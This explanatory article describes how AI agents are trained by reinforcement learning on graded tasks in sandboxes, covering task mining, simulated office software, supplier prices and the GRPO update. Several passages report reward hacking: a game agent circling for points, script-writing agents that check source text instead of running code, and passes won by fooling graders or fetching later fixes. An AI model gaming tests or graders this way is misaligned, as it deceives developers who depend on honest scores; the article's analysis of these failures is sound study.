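# Reinforcement learning in sandboxed task environments: how AI agents are trained on graded tasks, and where the method fails

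## How an agent is trained on graded tasks

Reinforcement learning in sandboxed task environments trains AI agents by trial and error. An *agent* here is a language model that acts through tools (a command line, a browser, a spreadsheet program) over many steps, unlike a plain chatbot, which only writes an answer. The developer gives the agent a task, lets it try, and has a program score the attempt. The developer then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make whatever scored well more likely. Developers repeat this cycle over large collections of tasks, with many attempts at each.

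An *environment* consists of the actions available to the agent and whatever determines their effects, including the tools, the files and the state of a simulated application. A *sandbox* is the isolated container or virtual machine in which a single attempt runs, so that a careless command can damage only a disposable copy. A *task* consists of an instruction, a starting state and a *grader*, which is a program, or sometimes a second language model, that scores the result. The score is the *reward*, often just 1 for success and 0 for failure. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the score.

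For the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them, and collected examples of environments. One environment is a copy of Airbnb, where the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates. The agent clicks and types its way through the site, and the grader checks its final answer. Another is a copy of Excel, where the agent has to turn a raw dataset into a pivot table and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Most mathematics problems need no environment, because the model can answer without interacting with anything.

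### One bug, from the report to the weights

Suppose that an open-source date library counts 28 days in February 2024. A user reports the error on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. A programmer writes a fix and adds a test that expects 29, and the project accepts both. (The library is invented. The procedure is not.)

*SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark for coding models, built its tasks from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. It selected those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the test files. It then ran the new tests before and after the rest of the change was applied, and kept a candidate only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This process reduced about 90,000 pull requests to 2,294 tasks. Many training tasks have the same form.

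The starting state is the code just before the fix. A project's history is a chain of commits, or saved versions, each with its own identifier. The survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026) explains that the project's name and one identifier are therefore enough to recover that state exactly. The training system loads this version into a fresh sandbox. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, every attempt gets its own sandbox, with network restrictions that the agent cannot change. The system also hides the project's history while the agent works, because the agent might otherwise look up the later commit that contains the real fix.

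The agent starts with the text of the bug report and access to the code. It does not see the tests that will decide its score, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes for a human-checked selection of these tasks. In a rollout on the date library, the model might first write a command that lists the files. The system runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the text the model is working from. The model then searches for "February", opens the file that turns up, runs three lines of Python to confirm that the function returns 28, rewrites the leap-year condition, runs the project's existing tests, and submits.

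The grader then runs two sets of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed on the old code and should pass on the new code. Here, that set includes the test that checks for 29 days. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed before and should still pass, such as one that checks for 28 days in February 2023. The second set catches fixes that break other cases, such as making the function return 29 for every February, which would fix the reported bug but give the wrong answer in non-leap years.

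*SWE-Master* (2026), a project that trained coding agents in this way, gives a reward of 1 if every test in both sets passes and 0 otherwise. An agent that finds the right function but misplaces a bracket gets the same 0 as an agent that does nothing. Agents that ran out of their budget earned nothing for partial progress, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. The team responded by forcing a submission when the budget ran out, so that the tests could run on whatever code existed by then. It also excluded any attempt whose container had failed to start, since a 0 would have penalised the model for a failure it didn't cause.

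The last step is to update the model's weights. While the agent works, *LEGO-RL* records each token the model writes (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the probability the model gave it. Finished attempts and their rewards go into a buffer. A training program uses the buffer to compute new weights and sends them to the servers that run the model, so the next attempts come from a slightly different agent. Roughly, the model becomes more likely to repeat what it wrote in attempts that scored better than its other attempts at the same task, and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the worse ones.

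Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that the reward is typically zero at every intermediate step and arrives only at the end. The same reward therefore applies to the whole attempt. A successful rollout on the date library reinforces the corrected leap-year condition, but also any pointless file listing that came before it. Training can distinguish the two only over many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in the successful ones.

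The developer wants the model to learn the habits that produced the patch, such as reproducing an error before editing anything, and hopes that they carry over to code the model has never seen. Nobody needs the patch itself, because the project fixed the bug long ago.

### What sets this apart from other training

A language model has already been through a great deal of training before it meets its first sandbox. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning, or training on good examples, comes next and uses nearly the same calculation. In both, the developer adjusts the weights to raise the sum of

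log P(next token | all the tokens before it)

over some text. Only the text differs. In pretraining it is whatever the developer could gather, and in fine-tuning it is a curated set of instructions with good responses, where only the response tokens count towards the sum.

In both cases, someone else wrote the text, and the model gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself and gets a grade for the whole. This gives it much less information to learn from, but people only need to be able to recognise a good solution, not write one first. The model can therefore find approaches that appear in no example, which makes the method attractive but also causes many of its problems.

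Barber and Denain point out that a developer can train an agent to imitate a single good transcript, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts at the same task that differ in their scores. If all the attempts pass or all fail, the common algorithms have no difference in scores to learn from.

Training on human preferences, in its classic form, is also reinforcement learning. It came to large language models earlier, and Yang and colleagues date its first use at scale to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. People (or other models) choose the better of two answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward is therefore a prediction of what a person would like. For the date library, this would mean judging which of two patches looks better to a reader,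 rather than running the hidden tests to check whether the function returns 29.

Reinforcement learning that uses tests as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published training recipe, introduced the term for a method that keeps the objective from preference training but replaces the reward model with a verification function. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also defines RLVR by its use of signals that a program can check. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) says more loosely that fine-tuning teaches a model form, preference training teaches it taste, and verifiable rewards teach it judgement.

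A program that runs tests is cheap and consistent, and fluent prose does not affect its scores, but it measures only what the tests cover. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many different solutions will pass the same unit tests, while some of them make better engineering trade-offs. If each of these solutions earns a reward of 1, training does not favor the better ones.

Developers run these methods in sequence, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. *Tulu 3*, for example, applied verifiable rewards after fine-tuning on preferences.

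### From video games to office software

Most of this setup is older than the language models now trained in it. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was a platform of about a thousand environments, mostly Flash games, but also Atari games and browser tasks such as filling in a flight booking. Each environment came as a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run and is still a common way to deliver environments. The agent received the pixels of a screen and sent back keystrokes and mouse movements, while a separate channel carried the reward. Graders were already scarce. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games in the first release had a reward function, because OpenAI could not read the score from a game's memory, as it could with Atari games, and had to build software to read it off the screen.

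Universe lacked a capable model to put in it. In the standard method of the time, as OpenAI described it, agents started from nothing and would "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" until something earned a reward. This hardly worked on some of the browser tasks, because an agent that presses keys at random will almost never book a flight, and so almost never earns the reward it is supposed to learn from. OpenAI's agents learned those tasks by imitating recordings of people instead. A pretrained language model starts in a far better position because it has already learned from text such as manuals, and some of its first attempts succeed.

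OpenAI's experiments with Universe also produced the best-known case of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward without doing the task as its designer intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

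OpenAI applied training on graded tasks to language models at large scale with o1 in September 2024, using mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. The training shaped the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. These are the company's own figures, and the gap does not reflect the training alone, because o1 also spent more time thinking about each problem. OpenAI also reported that accuracy kept rising as it put more computing power into the reinforcement learning.

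By December 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tasks had also changed. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* presented a coding agent whose model had been trained through reinforcement learning on real programming work in a variety of environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments were moving beyond a repository with two sets of tests to include tools that programmers use, such as an issue tracker and an editor. Their interviewees saw office work (expense reports, slides, customer records) as a major area of growth, and demand was rising for long tasks that span several applications.

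Such work is on a much larger scale than a boat race or an algebra problem. *The Training Grounds* (Lee, 2026), an overview of environments for language-model agents, cites a benchmark of office operations with 164 database tables and 512 tools. It also cites a model whose training scored individual steps across as many as 600 tool calls. Relying on a single score at the end becomes more of a problem as tasks get longer, and scoring individual steps is one way to address it.

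### Loose words, and other uses for the same environments

Sources define "environment" and "task" differently. In the older theory of reinforcement learning, the environment includes the reward function and the range of possible starting states, and a task is one starting state. Barber and Denain report that some people in the industry use "environment" for a single container with one task, while others use it for a collection of containers with many tasks. Lee's definition is broader still and includes the set of tasks, the grader, and the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools.

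People confuse "environment" and "task" because some environments hold many tasks and others hold only one. A simulated spreadsheet program takes a lot of work to build and can support hundreds of tasks, so it makes sense to count the environment and its tasks separately. A code repository at a given commit is easy to set up and often holds exactly one task, in which case the two words mean nearly the same thing. A claim that a model trained on some number of "environments" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether each task was counted as its own environment.

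The same environments also have uses outside reinforcement learning, such as testing. A benchmark runs the agent in the sandbox and grades it in the same way, but doesn't update its weights. An agent that cheats on a benchmark therefore shows a tendency it already had, while cheating that earns a reward in training makes the agent more likely to cheat again.

Using the same material for training and testing makes the test unreliable. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives this as a reason for no longer reporting scores on that benchmark, saying that results increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen during training. The scores are no longer a good guide to how well current models program, though the format of the tasks is still a good guide to how training tasks work.

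A developer can also run an agent through the environment, keep the transcripts of successful attempts, and train a model to imitate them. Barber and Denain heard that this suits cases where good attempts are easy to get but a reliable grader is not. One founder thought that labs behind the frontier use it more, because reinforcement learning at scale is hard to set up. Most demand is still for training. An employee of one startup put requests for reinforcement-learning environments at perhaps 10 to 20 times those for benchmarks. The grader's quality matters for all of these uses. For example, a developer who selects transcripts by score alone will keep the ones that passed by a trick, and the next model will learn to do the same.

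## Where the tasks and sandboxes come from

Developers and their suppliers make training tasks in three main ways. They collect fixed bugs from the histories of software projects, build working copies of websites and office programs, or have language models write the software, tasks and graders together. A generated environment can cost less than a dollar, while a faithful copy of a large commercial product can cost hundreds of thousands. With all three methods, checking that a task works is usually harder than making it.

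### Mining code repositories

Large collections of coding tasks are still based on SWE-bench's method, which takes an accepted fix and restores the code from just before it. Building a container in which the old code runs is harder than restoring it, because every project has its own dependencies and build tools, often several years out of date. *DockSmith* (2026) presents a model trained to build these containers. On a container-building benchmark, the model got the tests to go from failing to passing in 39.72% of cases, the best result for an open model at the time.

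Alibaba's Qwen team automated the whole process on a very large scale. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, started from 33.3 million pull requests made between 2021 and 2025. They dropped those that changed too much code or had no tests, and favoured those that pointed to a reported issue. About a million remained, and each went through the same steps:

1. A language model splits the pull request into a test patch and a fix patch. For the invented date library, the new test that expects 29 days goes into the test patch, and the corrected leap-year condition goes into the fix patch.
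2. An agent opens the old code in a sandbox, adds the tests and installs whatever the project needs.
3. The agent writes a grading script. The script runs the project's own tests or, where those are awkward to start, new tests that the agent writes.
4. The system runs the script on the buggy code and on the fixed code. The script has to fail on the buggy code and pass on the fixed code. If it doesn't, the agent sees the result and tries again.
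5. During this loop, a language model also reads each script and rejects any that never runs the project's code.

The retries in step 4 raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94% on a set of pull requests held back for testing. Step 5 is needed because the building agents take shortcuts. A script can tell the two versions apart without running either by searching the source file for the text of the fix, which in the date library might be "% 400". That script would fail a correct fix written differently and pass a broken function that happened to contain the same characters. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that separated the two versions 85% of the time, but the figure fell to 77.81% after Chen and colleagues threw out the scripts that took such shortcuts.

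The full run succeeded on 75.9% of the candidates. A further batch used the pull request's own description in place of a bug report, bringing the total to 807,693 environments from 52,960 repositories. Many still have faults, including vague instructions, containers that don't match the stated requirements and tests that check something other than what the task asks for. The team built a second agent to judge quality, and it was right on 78.72% of the examples that people had labelled.

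A 30-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on these environments improved from about 32% to 42% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. The 42% is the peak of the training curve, so it somewhat overstates the result, but ten points is a large gain.

Newer pipelines often replace SWE-bench's FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS tests with a single script that reports success or failure, because their agents may write tests that were never in the project. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tell their script-writing agent to run only the tests relevant to the issue. This is faster but less likely to catch a fix that breaks something elsewhere.

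Fu and colleagues also published what it cost to build their collection, OpenSWE. They began with 572,114 pull requests from Python projects and ran 64 machines for about two weeks. This produced 45,320 working environments for $891,000, or about $20 each. They then had a model attempt each task four times and kept the tasks it solved once or twice. That step cost another $576,000 and left roughly 9,000 environments, fewer than 2% of the original pull requests, at about $160 each in total.

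Fu and colleagues give two examples of tasks that such filtering has to catch. In one, the issue called for a check on a commit's full identifier, but the tests were based on its first seven characters. An agent that followed the issue could fail the tests, so they count the task as unsolvable. In the other, the issue named the file to change and the exact string to replace, so the agent had nothing to work out.

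Fu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified after training on OpenSWE, compared with 50.2% for the same starting model trained on an older collection, SWE-rebench. OpenSWE is more than twice as large as the part of SWE-rebench they used, so the higher score could come from better tasks, more tasks, or both. They trained on transcripts of successful attempts and did no reinforcement learning, so the result is evidence about imitation.

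One way to save money is to build fewer containers. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a pipeline that builds them for at most ten pull requests per project. It runs the remaining pull requests' tests in the closest existing container and discards the pull requests that fail. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, commercial vendors also spend huge sums on companies' private repositories, which contain real bugs and the fixes that the companies' engineers wrote.

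### Copies of websites and office software

Office work leaves no such record of problems with tested solutions, and live services are poorly suited to training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, point out that many offer no public interface for programs, and that an agent in training has to interact with its environment thousands of times. Some companies also object to agents. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site. A booking made on a real hotel site also remains after the attempt ends, whereas a copy of the site can be reset before the next one.

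The builder of a copy has to choose whether the agent will call functions directly, control a browser through commands, or look at screenshots and click. In the Airbnb copy that Barber and Denain describe, the agent receives a structured text version of the page with its buttons and fields. The builder then writes the application, including features such as working filters, and fills it with plausible data, such as listings with prices.

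A sandbox also needs tasks and a way to grade them. In a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service, the agent might have to find the five-year growth rate of each company on a list, and the grader compares its figures with the correct ones. A slide deck has no correct answer, so it is scored against a rubric, a list of criteria. ChinaTalk gives the example of a vendor that builds a copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write the rubric. The same experts can look for bugs in the copy.

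A test published by Halluminate, a nine-person startup that builds simulated workplaces for finance, illustrates how elaborate office tasks have become. According to Inc. Russia, in one task the agent must prepare amendments to a contract from a data room of 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings. The terms change along the way, so the agent has to find the latest instructions and leave everything else unchanged. Specialists who work on such deals wrote and checked the test's 88 tasks, and the best of seven frontier models averaged 51%. Halluminate uses the findings from this test of existing models to decide which training environments to build.

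Realistic copies of websites and software are expensive to build. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and one of their interviewees mentioned figures around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack. Cheaper copies are often bad. One lab researcher complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that people let a language model write the site and barely check it. An agent trained on such a site may learn to work around bugs that the real product doesn't have.

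### Environments written by models

Language models can also generate whole environments, usually with more checking. Wang and colleagues gave a model the names of 100 popular websites and had it invent 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop. For each scenario, the model wrote ten tasks. It then designed a database to support them, filled it with sample records, and wrote the tools an agent uses to read and change the data. Finally, it wrote code for each task that compares the database before and after an attempt.

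The pipeline ran each generated component and, if it crashed, returned the error message to the model for another try, up to five times. The resulting collection, AgentWorldModel-1K, has 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. Generating an environment and its ten tasks cost about 57 cents on average.

Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of the environments, and the models found bugs in 74% and 83% of them. Most of the bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, but the models also judged 14% and 11.5% of the tasks to be blocked, meaning that a fault in the environment prevented the agent from completing them. The models judged about half the tasks in EnvScaler, a competing collection, to be blocked.

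Models could still learn from the environments. Wang and colleagues used 526 of them, with 3,315 tasks, to train models by reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.83 to 65.94 on a function-calling benchmark, and from 26.44% to 33.45% on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. The model trained on EnvScaler scored higher on τ²-bench (39.39%), but its function-calling score fell far below its starting point.

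Training a smaller model on 10 generated environments made it much worse, but training it on 100 made it better and 526 made it better still, which suggests that variety matters. The gains on function calling were concentrated in the simple problems, where the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 26.7 points, compared with 1.1 points on the hard ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried using GPT-5 to simulate the environment, inventing a reply to each tool call with no database behind it. After training this way, the same 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on function calling than it had before training. Unlike a database, which is consistent and takes little compute, a language model can contradict what it said three steps earlier, and it has to run again at every step, which slows training.

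*Agent World Model* starts with the tasks and builds software to fit them. The Chinese technology company Meituan works in nearly the opposite order. Its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that starts with the software, then establishes a solution, and only then creates the task.

Given a short description of a domain, a model designs a set of tools and the databases behind them, then writes the code. Unit tests and a debugging agent check the code, and more than 95% of the designs turn into working tools. The system then builds a graph of which tools depend on which. In a travel domain, for example, the tool that cancels a booking needs a booking number from the tool that makes bookings. Meituan made such graphs for over 20 domains, each with more than 60 tools.

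To make a task, the system picks a chain of tools from the graph, such as searching for a flight, booking it and changing the seat. It fills the database with records that let every step succeed. A model then writes a request that requires this chain, a profile of the user and a grading rubric. Because the chain is a working solution, the task is solvable as long as the request and rubric match it. The rubric goes through several rounds of checks to make sure it accepts any valid chain and rejects incomplete ones.

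An environment with just three tools would make the solution obvious, so the system adds more, but only tools whose dependencies are all already in the database. Adding tools at random can leave the records inconsistent, and training then penalises the model when a correct sequence of actions fails. Each environment ends up with at least 20 tools, and the company trained on more than 10,000 environments. The finished model scored 88.2% on τ²-bench, but that score reflects all of its training, so it is weak evidence about the environments alone.

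Other pipelines start from real data or written guides. In *Agent-World* (2026), an agent searches the web for material on a theme and turns it into a database, and a coding agent then writes and tests tools that operate on the database. *Terminal-World* (2026) starts from agent skills, which are short guides to what a procedure achieves, when it applies and how to carry it out. A skill describes both the goal and the method, so a model can derive the task instruction, the starting state and a worked solution from it.

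*Terminal-World* is one of several projects that generate tasks for the command line, where everything is text and nobody has to draw an interface. *Endless Terminals* (2026) gives the motive for them: existing benchmarks have hundreds of tasks at most, too few for robust training. The reported gains are real but modest:

- *Terminal-World* made 5,723 environments and reports a 4.5-point improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, with 85 times less data than an earlier collection. Its data includes demonstrations from a stronger model.
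- *SETA* (2026) released over 4,500 environments. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them by reinforcement learning reached 12% on the same benchmark, the best reported result for a model of that size trained this way.

### What a good task needs

A good task has a clear instruction, a starting state that the system can restore exactly, no copy of the answer that the agent can access, and some proof that a solution exists.

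Clear instructions are hard to get automatically. People who report bugs write for readers who know the project, and may leave out details that the tests depend on. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) therefore runs each generated task to check whether it is solvable, and scores the wording of the instruction against a rubric. Tasks that fail either check go back for repair.

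The reset has to be exact because training compares many attempts at the same task. If a download fails in one sandbox and works in another, the scores differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. Fu and colleagues found that network timeouts were a common cause of failed builds, so they prepared images with each version of Python already installed and copied the project's code from a local store. Wang and colleagues keep the state of each environment in a small database, which is easy to restore.

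Task designers have to anticipate where an agent might find the answer. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried that models might search the web for the solution, or look it up in later commits unless the system hides them, as *LEGO-RL* does. Fu and colleagues deleted every transcript in which the agent had used "git pull", which downloads newer versions of the code that may include the fix.

A mined task is known to have a solution because the project's own fix passes the tests. For a task written by hand, a person has to solve it to show that a solution exists. One founder told Barber and Denain that if a model never succeeds at a task, the task may be infeasible, unless a second annotator has solved it without seeing the answer (a "blind solve"). Buyers usually also want the model to succeed at least occasionally.

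Without proof that a task can be solved, it is difficult to tell a hard task from a broken one. In the *Agent World Model* experiments, each model failed every training attempt at 24% to 28% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their tasks are challenging. Some surely are, but given the share of blocked tasks that their own inspections found, many of the others may be impossible.

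### Prices and suppliers

The best public information on what labs pay for tasks and environments comes from Barber and Denain's interviews, which Epoch AI published in January 2026. Most interviewees who discussed prices said a single task costs between $200 and $2,000. A very complex software task might cost $20,000, but that is rare. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. These figures are the impressions of 18 people, half of whom answered in writing and some of whom sell environments.

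Each attempt at a task also uses computing power. Mechanize, a company that makes such tasks, estimates that training spends about $2,400 of compute on each one. The estimate assumes 320 attempts (64 at a time, with the task used five times) of about 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. Because a lab that saves money on a poor task still pays to run it, *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), by the company's founders, concludes that labs should buy fewer and better tasks. It also argues that generated tasks are less diverse and give weaker feedback.

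Mechanize has an interest in this conclusion, and its estimate may be high. jsd, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, put the compute for a hard software task at only $10 to $1,000. Both calculations assume similar numbers of attempts, but Mechanize puts the cost of each attempt at $7.50, while jsd puts it between 10 cents and $1. At the bottom of jsd's range, a $2,000 task costs far more than the compute it uses. jsd still broadly agrees with Mechanize, because it makes sense to spend about as much on a task as on training with it, and a lab can reuse a task in several training runs.

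The generated collections partly answer Mechanize, because a developer can make many more tasks than it needs and discard most of them. But OpenSWE's filtering cost nearly two-thirds as much as building the environments, and it relied on a model that could already solve some of the tasks. This filtering works less well at the frontier, where the most useful tasks are ones no existing model solves reliably.

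Barber and Denain report that labs get tasks from specialised startups, older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing that used to sell mainly human-labelled data, and software companies that know their own products. Labs also build environments themselves, which avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. One founder had seen "substantially more in-housing".

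Later reports give revenues and investments rather than prices per task, but they suggest that demand has kept growing. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI's head of product for environments says that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning in February, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Halluminate's chief executive claims that the company has annualised revenue of over $50 million and that its customers include four of the five large American labs with closed models. In July, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). According to Inc. Russia, Mercor agreed that month to buy Deeptune, an environment startup that had raised $43 million in March.

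Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from model developers, according to fundraising documents that The Information obtained and 周 (2026) cites in *揭秘Mercor*. This total covers all of Mercor's work, so it doesn't measure spending on environments. American vendors also reportedly sell about $500 million of data a year to Chinese labs, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that this estimate covers data labelling in general and that nobody has published a separate figure for environments.

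The trade with China shows why exclusivity is worth paying for. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese labs have bought the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because they see an American lab's purchase as a sign of quality. Vendors want to sell each environment quickly and to as many labs as possible, because an extra copy costs them almost nothing and the environment loses value as models improve.

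### The labour of quality control

Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main limit on growth. One founder said the company could earn more if it could make more tasks at the required standard. "Finding the experts isn't that hard", another said, but managing them is. A supplier has to check that contractors haven't just had a language model write the tasks, make sure someone has verified each task, and keep people motivated through repetitive work. Checking one grader for ways to cheat can take many rounds.

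Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* that labs want three to four times as many experts as his company can supply. He has a business interest in stressing the shortage, but both accounts may be right, because a company can have plenty of applicants and few who write good tasks.

Expert time is also expensive compared with the price of a task. Mercor reports average pay of $111 an hour, and it passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. At those rates, a $200 task would pay for a little over an hour of an expert's time and a $2,000 task for about twelve hours. In that time, experts have to write the task, build the grader, solve the task blind and fix any problems. People can't have spent much time checking the cheaper tasks.

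Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes how this pressure reached one contractor, a communications specialist who worked for a leading lab through a talent broker. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she was not paid for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled in the same period, which left workers competing for the available work. Her account is one person's experience and concerns AI training work in general. Still, a supplier that doesn't pay for extra time should not expect workers to spend it looking for flaws in a task.

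The work also goes out of date. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that an environment must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving frontier models. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who writes problems for Surge AI, said he wrote some that he was sure no model would solve for two years, but when he gave them to the latest ChatGPT, he had the answer in half an hour.

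## How scores change the model

After a batch of rollouts, the training program uses the text the model wrote in each attempt, and the reward for each attempt, to update the model's billions of weights. The standard method is the *policy gradient* (the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, here the model). GRPO, the most common version for language models, requires little math beyond averaging.

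### The policy gradient

Suppose the model has only two ways of handling the bug in the date library. In 20% of rollouts, it reproduces the error before editing anything and passes. In the other 80%, it edits the code straight away and fails. The average reward is then 0.2, and training can raise it only by making the model reproduce the error more often.

If a small change to the weights made the model do this 21% of the time instead of 20%, the average reward would rise by 0.01. A real model can write endlessly many different rollouts, so the training program can't list them all and has to work from a sample. For any rollout in the sample, it can calculate how much a change to the weights would raise that rollout's probability in relative terms. Here the relative increase is 5%, because 21 is 5% more than 20. Rollouts that reproduce the error make up 20% of the sample, and 20% of 5% is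 0.01, which matches the rise in average reward.

The same reasoning works for any number of possible rollouts. A small relative change in a number equals the change in its logarithm, so

change in average reward = average over rollouts of [reward × change in log P(rollout)]

The program calculates the right-hand side for every weight and moves each weight a little in the direction that increases the expected score. Yang and colleagues give the general form of this result, the policy gradient theorem. They note that its simplest version, the REINFORCE algorithm, gives estimates that are right on average but very noisy.

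The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. The sandbox's output also shapes the rollout, but the program leaves out its tokens because the model's weights don't determine them. Fine-tuning raises the same sum for text that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning therefore resembles fine-tuning on the model's own attempts, with each attempt's log-probability multiplied by a number that depends on its score.

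If that number is just the reward, a failed rollout contributes nothing, and a success counts as much on a task the model nearly always passes as on one it nearly always fails. Developers fix this by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward on that task. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the formula's average, because probabilities add up to 1 and a gain for some rollouts is a loss for others. In the example, the 20% gain 5% each and the 80% lose 1.25% each, which cancels out. But the subtraction makes an estimate from a small sample much less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

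### GRPO, with two worked groups

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model. It works in four steps:

1. Run a group of rollouts on the same task.
2. Subtract the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward.
3. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean.
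4. Use the result as the advantage of every token the model wrote in that rollout.

When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share m of the group passes, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)).

If 2 of the 8 rollouts in a group pass, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

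In a group of 64 attempts where 1 passes, the mean score is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the standard deviation is 0.124. The passing attempt has an advantage of +7.94, and each of the 63 failures has an advantage of −0.13.

The number is large because the success is rare, not because the group is large. If 16 of the 64 attempts passed, the pass rate would again be 25% and each pass would again get +1.73. So a lone success in a group of 64 gets 4.6 times the weight of a success on a task that the model passes a quarter of the time.

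The calculation doesn't depend on how the rollout passed. After 63 failures, every token of the passing attempt gets +7.94, whether the model found the leap-year condition, passed because a test was unreliable, or fooled the grader. In the last two cases, the update also makes 63 honest attempts slightly less likely. If a task has no legitimate solution, every pass comes from a faulty test or a fooled grader.

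This doesn't mean that rare successes dominate training as a whole. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the exact update for a group with pass-or-fail rewards:

update = standard deviation × (average direction of the passes − average direction of the failures)

A "direction" here is the change to the model's parameters that would make a rollout more likely. The multiplier is 0.43 for 2 passes in 8 and 0.12 for 1 pass in 64, so the task with one pass changes the model less overall. But passes and failures each make up half of the update by weight, so a single pass accounts for half by itself. If that rollout passed by luck, there are no other passes to reduce its effect.

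The policy gradient formula holds only for small changes to the model that wrote the rollouts. Since generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, developers often make more than one update from the same batch. GRPO therefore uses clipping, a safeguard from an older algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set amount, often 20%, in the direction its advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. The original GRPO also penalises the model for drifting from a saved reference copy.

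### What changes without the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the division by the standard deviation because it weights tasks differently depending on their difficulty. A variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", drops this division, so its advantage is just the reward minus the group's mean. RLOO, an almost identical method, compares each rollout's reward with the mean of the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor, 8/7 in a group of 8.

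| Passes in the group | Pass, GRPO | Failure, GRPO | Pass, no division | Failure, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |
| 1 of 64 | +7.94 | −0.13 | +0.98 | −0.02 |

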